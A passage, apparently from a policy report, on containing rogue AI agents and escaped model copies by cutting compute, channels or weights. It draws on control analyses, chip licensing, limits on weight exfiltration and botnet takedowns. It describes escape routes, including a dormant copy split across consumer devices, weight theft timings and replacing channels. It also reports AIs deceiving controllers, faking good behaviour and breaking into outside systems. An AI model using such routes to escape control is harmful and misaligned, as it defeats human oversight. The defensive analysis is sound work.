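| Both channels | 3 hours | 1 day | 320,000 |

If the investigators need two quiet days to find whatever the agents have planted, cutting the compute is the best choice. Removing the weights would also give them enough time, but it would take longer and affect sixty times as many people. Closing the channels would stop the attack soonest, but the agents would have a way out again after a day.

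The company could also combine the cuts by closing both channels at hour 3, cutting the compute at hour 6 and then reopening the channels. The attack would end three hours sooner than with the compute cut alone, and the 320,000 people who depend on the channels would lose them for only three hours.

Each cut also stops the agents in a different way. Closing the channels contains them but leaves them running. Cutting off compute shuts them down. Removing the weights comes closest to eradicating them, although any stolen passwords and planted files would remain.

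Some errors in the tree matter much more than others. If the staff overlook something the agents can't do without, they may miss an easier cut, but if they overlook a fourth source of compute, the compute cut fails entirely. They should also look for anything that several parts have in common. If the research and test clusters shared a power supply, for example, the staff could cut off all three known sources of compute with two removals.

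### The same tree in three situations

The best cut depends on where the agents are running. If they belong to a customer of an authorised service, every request to the model carries that customer's key, so the key belongs in the tree as another thing they need. Suppose the company can cancel the key in six minutes, and 5,000 people use the customer's website. The agents can't resume until somebody issues a new key or they steal one. Cancelling the key is far better than any of the other cuts, and the company can leave its clusters alone.

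That option isn't available in the internal rogue deployment, because the agents load the weights themselves and don't need a key. The company has to target the compute instead.

If there is an outside copy of the AI, responders can't reach its weights, so they lose the only single point of failure. Suppose the copy has three new sources of compute: a cloud account under a false name, which takes responders 12 hours to remove and the copy 8 hours to replace; some hijacked office computers, which take 72 hours to remove and 24 to replace; and a server in a country that is slow to cooperate, which takes 120 hours to remove and 48 to replace.

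If responders remove each source as soon as possible, the cloud account is down from hour 12 to hour 20, the office computers from hour 72 to hour 96, and the server from hour 120 to hour 168. The agents always have at least two sources left, so they never stop. If responders wait and remove all three together at hour 120, the agents stop for eight hours, but only after running undisturbed for five days.

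The channels are a better target in this case. The copy uses a web address, which takes 24 hours to close and 20 to replace, and an account with a messaging company, which takes 36 hours to close and 10 to replace. Closing both at hour 36 contains the agents for ten hours, which is still well short of two days. Slowing the fastest replacement would extend this. If the messaging company started checking new customers, so that a replacement account took 30 hours, containment would last 20 hours, until the AI replaced the web address. Spending the same effort on the web address instead would add no time. How quickly a real AI could replace such channels is disputed.

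Who can make the cut also depends on the situation. The developer can make both inside cuts itself, but for the outside copy it can only ask the messaging company to act. RAND notes that planners who analyse their own side sometimes find that an ally or a neutral party matters more to the mission than they do. By Eikmeier's test, the messaging company may be the centre of gravity of the response.

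### Four tests for a critical vulnerability

A requirement is worth attacking if it passes four tests:

1. It is needed, meaning that it belongs to a minimal cut set that responders can complete.
2. It is reachable. Responders can find it, and they have the means and the authority to remove it in time.
3. It is slow to replace, compared with how long responders need for the next step.
4. It is tolerable to lose, for as long as bystanders will have to do without it.

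Joe Strange's definition of a critical vulnerability covers roughly the first two. The U.S. Army's *Target Analysis Process* describes a closer model for the others, which special forces call CARVER. Planners score each target from 1 to 10 for criticality, accessibility, recuperability, vulnerability, effect and recognizability. Recuperability is the time the enemy would need to replace, repair or bypass the target. A same-day replacement scores 1 or 2, and one that takes a month or more scores 9 or 10. Effect includes unwanted consequences for the local population. Planners add up the six scores and attack the targets with the highest totals first.

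CARVER works less well when the opponent has spares, because planners score the targets one at a time. In the invented case, the rented cloud account would get 1 or 2 for criticality because the agents could carry on without it, yet the best cut fails if the staff leave it out. The Army manual recognises that a target's criticality can depend on what else the enemy has, noting that railway bridges may be less critical when the enemy has few locomotives. But planners have to allow for this when they choose the scores, because adding the scores together doesn't account for it.

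Adding the scores also lets a target's high scores offset a weakness that should rule it out. The weights of the outside copy might score 10 for criticality and 10 for recuperability, but 1 for accessibility and 1 for vulnerability, a total of 22. The false cloud account might score 2, 1, 9 and 9 on the same factors, a total of 21. The weights would rank higher even though nobody can get at them. Responders would do better to treat the four tests as pass or fail, apply them to whole cuts, and compare drawbacks only among the cuts that pass.

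### Looking for failures in the controls

A rival method starts from the people who are supposed to be in control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers developed for industries where accidents kill people. Its premise is that accidents happen when control breaks down, which can occur even if every component works as designed.

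Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loop, in which a controller, such as the staff of an AI company, sends commands to the system and receives information about what it is doing. Next, they look for four ways a command can be unsafe: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it isn't needed, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these.

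Cutting the compute in the invented case could go wrong in all four ways. The staff might decide against it because too many customers would complain. They might mistakenly cut off agents that were doing authorised work. They might close the cloud account an hour after the agents had rented another, or switch the clusters back on before finding the planted files. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult because an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

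Controllers may know that they should take a system offline and still refuse, because the company needs the revenue, essential services depend on the system, powerful investors object, or the decision-makers have staked their reputations on it. In centre-of-gravity terms, the AI has requirements that responders can reach but are unwilling to remove.

The method allows for an AI that works against its own controllers, although Barrett and colleagues leave out malicious people and hostile AI agents from outside the system. In their kill switch example, the AI has goals that its designers did not intend, and it obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. In other scenarios, it behaves well during testing to hide its aims, feeds its controllers false information, or rejects a genuine command by claiming that the sender is an impostor. They also describe a well-intentioned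 AI that refuses a command because obeying would make the system dangerous.

They don't follow such an AI once it has left. They study a single control loop with human controllers and a system already in operation, and exclude interactions between several agents. Their worked example is a hypothetical AI that monitors chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags possible bomb threats. They don't compare STPA with other methods, and they leave open whether their framework would work for much more capable AI.

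The two methods therefore suit different stages of an incident. A developer that still controls the machines can use STPA to find out why its off switch might fail, and could check each cut in its plan against the four kinds of unsafe command. If a copy is running on machines the developer doesn't control, there may be no control loop left to repair. Responders then have to work from what the agents need and who can take it away.

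## The case for cutting off computing power or locking down the weights

Every copy of an AI needs both chips and weights to run, so either is a good candidate for the first target. The case for targeting chips is that an AI can hide its location and purpose but can't compute without hardware and electricity. Switching off the right machines will stop it however capable it is, and responders don't need to understand its goals first.

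### Circuit breakers and a ladder

Gruetzemacher built a full response plan on this argument in May 2026. He lists five things an AI needs to survive and ranks them roughly by how much harm shutting each one down would do to everyone else. Data centres rank lowest and power highest, so the hardware an AI runs on is also the least damaging of the five to switch off.

He restricts the plan to catastrophic incidents, and separates those in which people could regain control, though with extreme losses, from those in which they never could. For the second kind, he proposes only preventive measures. For example, robots could stop working unless a system under human control kept renewing a cryptographic authorisation.

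He then divides the recoverable incidents into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, no AI is trying to escape control. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow, until they drain a grid or a market. Breaking the connection between the agents ends the incident, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that are installed in advance, trip automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading in a crash on the same principle, and *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, cites similar systems at refineries and chemical plants. If a breaker fails, Gruetzemacher wants it to leave the agents disconnected.

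AI companies have started to build breakers of this kind. Axios reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry, a product from September 2026 that watches agents independently and can quarantine one within milliseconds.

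In an adversarial incident, the AI is working against the responders, and a circuit breaker that resets quickly would let it back in. Gruetzemacher therefore borrows the escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Each step is harsher than the last, needs approval from people with more authority, and stays in force until the responders have verified that the threat is gone.

Both approaches come in three classes:

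| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: measures within a single facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AIs sent against it |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Regulators' emergency shutdowns, splitting up national networks, emergency limits on compute | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, a joint international response |
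| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and factories, at catastrophic cost |

A class of measures is justified when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. For adversarial incidents, the choice also depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has penetrated infrastructure. Gruetzemacher uses "self-exfiltration window" for the short period after a capable AI escapes, when it still relies on chips and networks that responders can identify. The case for cutting off computing power is strongest during this window, and much weaker against a swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud accounts and personal devices.

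Gruetzemacher gives an example of how a dormant copy could return if responders relaxed containment before neutralising the threat. An AI splits its weights among a network of consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments are reported to be lifting their restrictions, the program restarts the AI with a prompt the AI wrote earlier. The restarted AI would run very slowly but would have information about how its first attempt failed.

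His remedies are less developed than his warning. Data centres could restart in a diagnostic "safe mode". Michael Vermeer of RAND has proposed a hunter-killer AI that would track down the rogue one, though Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the affected computers and networks would almost certainly work, but at enormous expense.

Gruetzemacher also leaves out detection, and says he doesn't explain how responders would tell an accidental incident from an adversarial one. The distinction matters because his two approaches have opposite rules for when to switch systems back on. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 fit neither description well, since they had no plan to survive but did work around obstacles. When responders can't tell which kind of incident they face, it seems safer to follow the adversarial rule for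 the machines involved and keep them off until someone has searched them.

### The hardware that one copy needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), gives a sense of the hardware involved. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the file takes up 5.6 terabytes (TB). Operators can shrink it by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, but this may make the model somewhat less accurate.

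The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB), and some newer chips have 288 GB.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 70 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. AI chips often come in servers of eight, so in practice the smallest version needs three H100 servers or one newer server. Either setup can serve many agents at once.

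Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces calculation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Someone could keep the weights on a home computer's disk and load the parameters used for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, that is up to 52 GB per token. A fast consumer disk reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take about seven seconds and a thousand-token answer about two hours. Keeping the most used parameters in memory would speed this up, but the copy would still be too slow to hack well, though it could be used to start another copy later.

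A data centre's electricity bill wouldn't reveal a single copy, because three H100 servers draw about 30 kilowatts, or 0.03% of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre. A cloud provider would have better clues, since it would see a customer upload a file of at least 1.4 TB, rent 24 linked chips and run them around the clock. It would also know which account or card was paying the bill of $1,728 a day, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour.

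None of this is suspicious in itself, because many businesses run large models the same way. The search would be far easier if the developer could tell the provider roughly when the copy started or which stolen password it was using. Whether an AI could avoid such providers by assembling hidden clusters is a separate dispute.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Responders can switch off only the chips they can reach. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a way to reach chips in other people's buildings. Each advanced data-centre chip would contain a security module, a protected component that checks whether the chip has up-to-date software and a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and without a renewal the module would stop the chip from working.

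An expiring licence is harder to thwart than a direct "stop" signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block such a signal. Blocking a licence renewal would only make the chip stop sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a variant in which the licence covers a fixed amount of calculation instead of a period of time. This variant is better suited to limiting large training runs than to stopping a stray copy, which calculates far less.

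Licences would work slowly in an emergency. If 30-day licences expire on staggered dates and the issuer stops renewing them on the day an AI escapes, the average chip will run for another 15 days and the last one for 30. Daily licences would shorten the wait, but a day's outage at the issuer could then stop every lawful user. The issuer would also have to know which chips the AI was using, or refuse to renew any licences. Licensing would therefore be more useful for denying an AI computing power in the long term than for stopping it quickly.

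CNAS argued in January 2024 that much of the technology already existed. iPhones, for example, use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps. Protecting it against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip was the hard part, and CNAS thought this would take leading firms 18 months to four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a stricter version, in which chips run only approved workloads, was two to five years away. It warned that such limits could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware.

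By December 2026, US lawmakers were closer to requiring chips to report their location than to requiring a way to shut them off. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who used to design chips, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he now co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring one.

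One way to track a chip is to time its reply to a signal from a server at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that the method is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" but has significant shortcomings, and recommends physical inspections alongside it.

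The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote in November that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group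 of chip-export measures for the defence bill. If the Act passes, responders may more easily learn which country a chip is in and whom to telephone, but they still won't be able to stop the chip themselves.

### Why the weights might come first

A shutdown of compute is never final, because an AI or its helpers can rent more chips. A developer that leaves a cluster running by mistake can switch it off an hour later, but one that lets the weights out can't correct the error, because nobody can recall a file that someone else has copied. On this view, responders should secure the weights first, even if theft looks unlikely, because they will get other chances to cut off the compute.

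Locking the weights is also much less disruptive than removing them. At the invented company with the rogue agents, removal left 900,000 people without a service. A lock prevents anyone from making new copies or moving old ones, but the copies already serving customers keep working. OpenAI locked weights during its July 2026 incident.

The large size of the weights file helps defenders. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this works against any method of attack, because if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

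Leading developers don't publish the size of their closed models. If one were as large as the 1.4 TB version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, copying its weights out over a fast business connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 19 minutes.

| Outbound limit for the whole site | Time to send 1.4 TB | Time to send 5.6 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 5 days |
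| 10 megabits per second | 13 days | 52 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days | 17 months |

Every cut in the invented company took at least three hours to take effect, so at the fastest rate the weights would be gone before any of them. At 100 megabits a second, even the ten-hour removal of the weights would finish with most of a day to spare. This suggests setting the limit so that sending the file takes longer than noticing and stopping the theft. If the staff need 24 hours to notice and six to respond, the limit should be about 100 megabits a second. The calculation should use the smaller file, since a thief would probably round the weights before sending them.

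The limit has to cover the whole site. An intruder with access to 10,000 servers would need to send only 140 megabytes from each, which might look like ordinary traffic.

A limit on outgoing data also has to let customers' normal traffic through. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits a second. At that rate, an intruder who took over the whole channel could carry away 1.4 TB in four days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the output, because text shrinks much more than weights do. If the text shrank tenfold, the company could lower the limit to 3.2 megabits a second, and the theft would take 40 days. A service that sends customers video could lower its limit much less this way.

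*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving the model's servers must answer an incoming request. An AI on those servers could then send messages out only while someone outside kept making requests, and identity checks on customers might reveal who that was. The paper also recommends being able to revoke access quickly.

Network limits can't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and a pocket-sized disk can hold 1.4 TB. Anthropic therefore also requires two people to authorise access to the weights. This is one of more than 100 security controls that it listed in 2025. At that time, it called its outbound network limits "preliminary" and expected that it would only later reach rates that would make theft very difficult.

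### Encryption, new keys and old checkpoints

Encrypted weights are useless without a secret key, so defenders can guard a key of a few dozen bytes instead of many terabytes of weights. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that would release weights only in encrypted form. However, the key has to be available wherever the model runs, and an intruder who controls the server may be able to copy the decrypted weights from memory unless the hardware protects them there too.

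During an incident, responders can rekey the weights by encrypting them again under a new key. The effect depends on what the intruder already has. If the intruder has stolen the old key but not the encrypted weights, rekeying makes that key useless, as long as the intruder can't reach any copy still encrypted with it. If the intruder has the encrypted weights but not the key, the responders must destroy every copy of the old key, because the new key protects only their own copy of the weights. If the intruder has both, rekeying doesn't protect the stolen copy.

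Responders also have to find all the weights. During training, engineers save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, in case a run fails or they want to compare versions. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model, and it may be in a less protected research folder. To quarantine checkpoints, staff move them to storage with no outside connection, cancel the existing permissions and let nobody load one without a second person's approval. They should also check the files against earlier records, because if the agents could write to the original storage, they might have altered a checkpoint that the company intends to restore.

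If a connection can copy everything in the folder in 19 minutes, a lock that takes an hour to apply is of little use. Most of this work therefore has to happen before an incident, so that someone can carry out the final steps quickly.

### Chips nobody can switch off

The main weakness of cutting off computing power is that it works only on hardware controlled by the responders or by someone who will cooperate with them. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each had the memory of an H100, they could hold about 25,000 copies of the 4-bit Kimi model. American licences wouldn't necessarily cover Chinese chips, and Huawei has announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own systems. Chips sold before any licensing law would also lack the security module.

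Gruetzemacher accepts part of this objection. His Class 1 measures assume that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can control, and he says the authorities must check this assumption when they face an adversary.

Supporters of the compute strategy can reasonably reply that a smuggled chip still has an owner, who presumably bought it to make money and doesn't want to give it to a rogue AI. The AI would have to rent the chip, steal time on it or persuade someone to let it use the chip, and each of these would take time and could expose it. Even an incomplete cut in computing power would leave the AI with fewer agents, running more slowly. That could slow a fast-moving incident enough for people to keep up, which is worthwhile even if the AI survives.

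### Models anyone can download

A different problem with locking down the weights is that the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, and a thief or an AI can download one legally. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as thirteenth overall and first among open models on Agent Arena, which rates models on real users' tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. For that kind of work, an agent that had lost access to its own model might perform about as well with an open one.

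How well the open model works as a substitute depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that only wants to finish a task could give the open model its notes and let it continue. An AI that wanted its own goals to survive would have more trouble, because the goals it picked up in training are in its weights. It could give the open model instructions or try to train it, but it couldn't be sure the result would have the same goals.

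A gap of some months between closed and open models can also matter a great deal. If a new closed model is the first that can break into well-defended systems, securing its weights gives defenders those months to fix the flaws it can find. Locking down weights is therefore most valuable for the newest models and becomes less valuable as open models catch up. The same trend strengthens the case for targeting compute, because once capable weights are freely available, the hardware to run them is one of the few things an AI still has to obtain.

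Locking the weights also doesn't stop agents that have already loaded them into memory. Advocates of weight security can answer that locking is a first step that makes switching off the servers more effective. A server that loses power also loses the weights in its memory, and the agents on it can't reload them if the stored copies are locked. The agents then can't run on that server again unless a copy of the weights got out before the lock was applied.

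## What botnet takedowns and incident response teach about where to strike

Police and security companies have spent years fighting hostile software on computers they can't switch off. Their usual target is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers whose owners seldom know that criminals are using them. Each computer runs a malicious program, or bot, that can steal passwords, send spam or install other malware. The law firm Hunton cites estimates that GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and one million computers by 2014.

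Defenders can't visit the owners of a million infected computers, so they usually target command and control, the channel through which the bots receive orders and report back. The operators are the centre of gravity by Eikmeier's test because they decide what the botnet does. The channel is a critical vulnerability because every bot depends on it and a court can often order somebody to hand it over.

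### How bots get their orders

In the simplest botnet, every bot contacts a central server. If police seize that server, the bots lose contact with their operator. Operators usually give the bots a domain name (such as example.com) instead of a fixed address, so that they can point the name at a new server within minutes. Police then have to seize the domain name as well as the server.

Some malware generates its own domain names. Every bot runs the same calculation on the day's date, gets the same list of names and tries them until it reaches a server. The operators can run the calculation in advance, register one name from a future date's list and have a server waiting. Defenders who extract the calculation from a captured bot can work out the same list and register or block the names first, but they have to get every name because the operators can use any one they miss.

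In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes commands along, so the botnet doesn't need a central server. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that instructions in GameOver Zeus could go out from any infected computer. Defenders can attack this design by filling the bots' lists with the addresses of their own machines, until the bots can no longer find each other.

With any of these designs, defenders can redirect the bots to a sinkhole, a server the defenders run. It sends no harmful commands and records the address of every computer that connects. CircleID (2009) describes how internet providers used such records to identify infected computers. A sinkhole leaves the malware installed, but defenders with full control of the channel can also send an uninstall command. This changes software on strangers' computers, so defenders normally get legal authority first.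 Police can also arrest the operators, who might otherwise build a new network.

### Conficker and the daily list of names

Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Early versions generated 250 domain names a day. Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group to block these names. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), an automatic system checked whether the group had blocked each name before its scheduled day and raised an alert about any it had missed. Occasionally the worm generated a name that somebody already owned, and the group warned the owner to expect a surge of traffic from infected computers.

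CircleID reports that the operators still registered some names before the group could. They also released a new version of the worm in early 2009. It registered domains more aggressively and began to use peer-to-peer communication, according to the *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. This version generated 50,000 names a day. SecurityWeek reports that they were spread over the domains of 103 countries and territories, whose registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and sometimes had to follow local laws that hindered blocking.

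Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 domain names, so one unblocked name would have reached about 1% of the bots that day. But a bot that received new software could pass it to others over the peer-to-peer network. In April 2009 the operators activated another version on computers they had already infected, which suggests that blocking names had not completely cut the operators off from their bots.

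The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review of the effort funded by the US government, found that nearly everyone interviewed thought the working group had kept the worm's creators from commanding the botnet. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* adds that the working group considered not cleaning the infected computers its biggest failure, and that it never identified the culprits, even though Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward.

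The infected computers kept checking for new instructions, so the defenders had to keep blocking domain names every day. A lapse might have let the operators regain control of the botnet. Removing the malware would have made the daily blocking unnecessary, but the group had no practical way to do that on millions of other people's machines.

### GameOver Zeus and two channels at once

GameOver Zeus was harder to disrupt because it had a peer-to-peer network and, as a backup, a generator that produced 1,000 domain names a week. If defenders had attacked only one, the bots could have used the other.

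The operation began on 30 May 2014, under a restraining order from a US court. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, describes months of technical analysis, legal work and investigation beforehand in *GameOver* (2014). The defenders isolated the bots from each other and took control of the backup domain names at the same time. According to eWeek's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, the court also let the government redirect the infected computers to clean servers, which could send victims instructions for removing the malware. The criminals had infrastructure in half a dozen countries, and the Department of Justice said the operation's success had depended heavily on close coordination with foreign police.

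In July the Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all of the active bots were communicating only with the government's substitute server, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%. Most of the malware was still installed, but the operators couldn't use it.

Brett Stone-Gross, a Dell SecureWorks researcher who worked on the case, had warned eWeek that there was "nothing stopping them from recreating the botnet from scratch". Within about six weeks of the takedown, researchers found a new version that had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domain names. The new version had to infect computers all over again and never approached the size of the original. US prosecutors had charged Evgeniy Bogachev, an administrator of the botnet, but he remained at large.

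### TrickBot, Emotet and Qakbot

TrickBot started as a banking trojan and became a way for ransomware gangs to get into companies. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against its servers, and within about a week it had disabled 62 of the 69 it first identified. The operators added 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those, for a total of 120 out of 128, or 94%. TrickBot survived because the remaining servers could still send the bots the addresses of new ones. US Cyber Command had reportedly tried another approach shortly before, sending the bots a false configuration that listed each computer's own address as the command server's, but the disruption was also temporary.

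Police used almost every method available against Emotet, which also sold access to other criminals. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took over several hundred servers and redirected the bots to machines under police control, and Ukrainian police arrested two people. The police then sent the bots an update that made Emotet uninstall itself on 25 April 2021. The update didn't remove other malware that Emotet had installed. Emotet returned about ten months after the takedown, and TrickBot helped rebuild it by installing it on computers that TrickBot controlled.

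In August 2023 the FBI and its partners redirected Qakbot's traffic to FBI servers, which sent the infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. They found more than 700,000 infected computers and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests. Microsoft saw a small new Qakbot campaign that December. By May 2025 the malware was again on an international target list (Riehle, 2025, *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*).

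| Botnet and year | What defenders did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Blocked domain names every day | A new version in April 2009, on computers already infected |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Took both channels together | A much smaller botnet, in about six weeks |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Disabled 94% of the servers they found | The same botnet, in weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Took the servers, uninstalled the malware, arrested two people | A rebuilt botnet, in about ten months |
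| Qakbot, 2023 | Redirected the bots and uninstalled the malware | Small campaigns, in less than four months |

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which Europol calls the largest international effort against the suppliers of ransomware gangs, runs in phases rather than relying on a single strike. In the first phase, in May 2024, police made four arrests, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024).

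| Phase | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | Over 100 | Over 2,000 |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, DanaBot, Bumblebee, TrickBot and others | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 | 257 |

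Several malware names appear twice in reports of the takedowns. The May 2025 phase produced 20 arrest warrants and targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the first takedowns, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. DanaBot was among its targets, but by November it had resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Police acted against StealC, which steals passwords, in June 2026. In November they dismantled another 102 of its servers, Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Those servers may have been new, or the June operation may have missed them.

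The server counts don't measure success very well. The November 2025 phase took more than four times as many servers as the phase a year later, but a botnet that rents a hundred cheap servers isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that needs ten. The number of computers the criminals still controlled six months afterwards would be more useful, but police announcements rarely include it.

Endgame's choice of target is probably its most useful idea for AI incidents. Police attack the tools that many ransomware gangs use to get their first access to a victim, instead of chasing each gang. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) says that this "strikes at the heart" of the criminal market. By Eikmeier's test, first-access malware is a requirement, because the gangs carry out the extortion and can buy access elsewhere. But many opponents share this requirement, so it is worth hitting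 even if each opponent recovers. Several rogue AI copies might similarly rent chips through the same careless reseller.

Police have also tried to reduce demand. In 2025 they used a seized database to trace people who had bought access through SmokeLoader, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*. They have taken away some of the tools criminals use to infect people. Palmer (2026) reports in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* that the June 2026 phase removed SocGholish, which offered visitors fake browser updates, from 15,000 websites.

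### Why some takedowns lasted longer

A takedown can last in two ways. The operators may not regain control of the old network, or they may fail to build a new one.

Keeping the operators from regaining their old network depends mainly on cutting every channel they could use to reach it. TrickBot's operators lost 94% of their known servers and kept their bots, while GameOver Zeus's operators lost both of their channels at once and never got their old bots back. A channel with backups poses the same problem as the invented company's three sources of compute, where leaving out one made the whole cut fail. Defenders also have to keep control of the channel for as long as the malware remains installed, unless they can uninstall it.

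Whether operators can rebuild a botnet depends on how easily they can infect more computers. Emotet's operators lost their bots, and two suspected members were arrested, but the group could use another gang's network to spread its malware again. The arrests evidently didn't reach enough of the people involved. GameOver Zeus came back only weakly, even though Bogachev remained free.

We can't separate these causes with only five cases, because the botnets also differed in size, operator skill and business model. A botnet can also last for years because nobody has tried hard enough to stop it. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, had been running since 2003 by the time CrowdStrike and police redirected more than 15,000 of its machines in 2026, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*.

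### Incident response goes for every foothold

Unlike a team taking down a botnet, a company with an intruder in its network owns the affected machines, so it can search and rebuild them. But the intruder may have several stolen passwords, a hidden program on one server and a new account on another, and any one of these could be enough to get back in. Incident responders therefore aim to remove every foothold as well as close the intruder's channel.

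NIST's 2012 guide divided the work into four phases:

1. Preparation.
2. Detection and analysis.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery.
4. Post-incident activity, in which the team reviews what happened and improves its preparation.

The phases could repeat during an incident. If the team found another infected machine while deleting malware, it went back to analysis, looked for more and contained those too.

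NIST replaced this cycle in Special Publication 800-61, revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new version divides the work into six functions. Three prepare an organisation (govern, identify and protect) and three deal with an incident (detect, respond and recover). The old cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as soon as they learn them. The new version also leaves out most technical instructions, because these change too quickly for a single document.

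The 2012 guide is therefore still useful for choosing how to contain an incident. It lists six criteria: the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the services that people would lose, the time and resources required, how fully the measure would work, and how long it would last. Four of these resemble the tests for a critical vulnerability. The military method has no equivalent of preserving evidence, because commanders seldom need to examine a target before destroying it.

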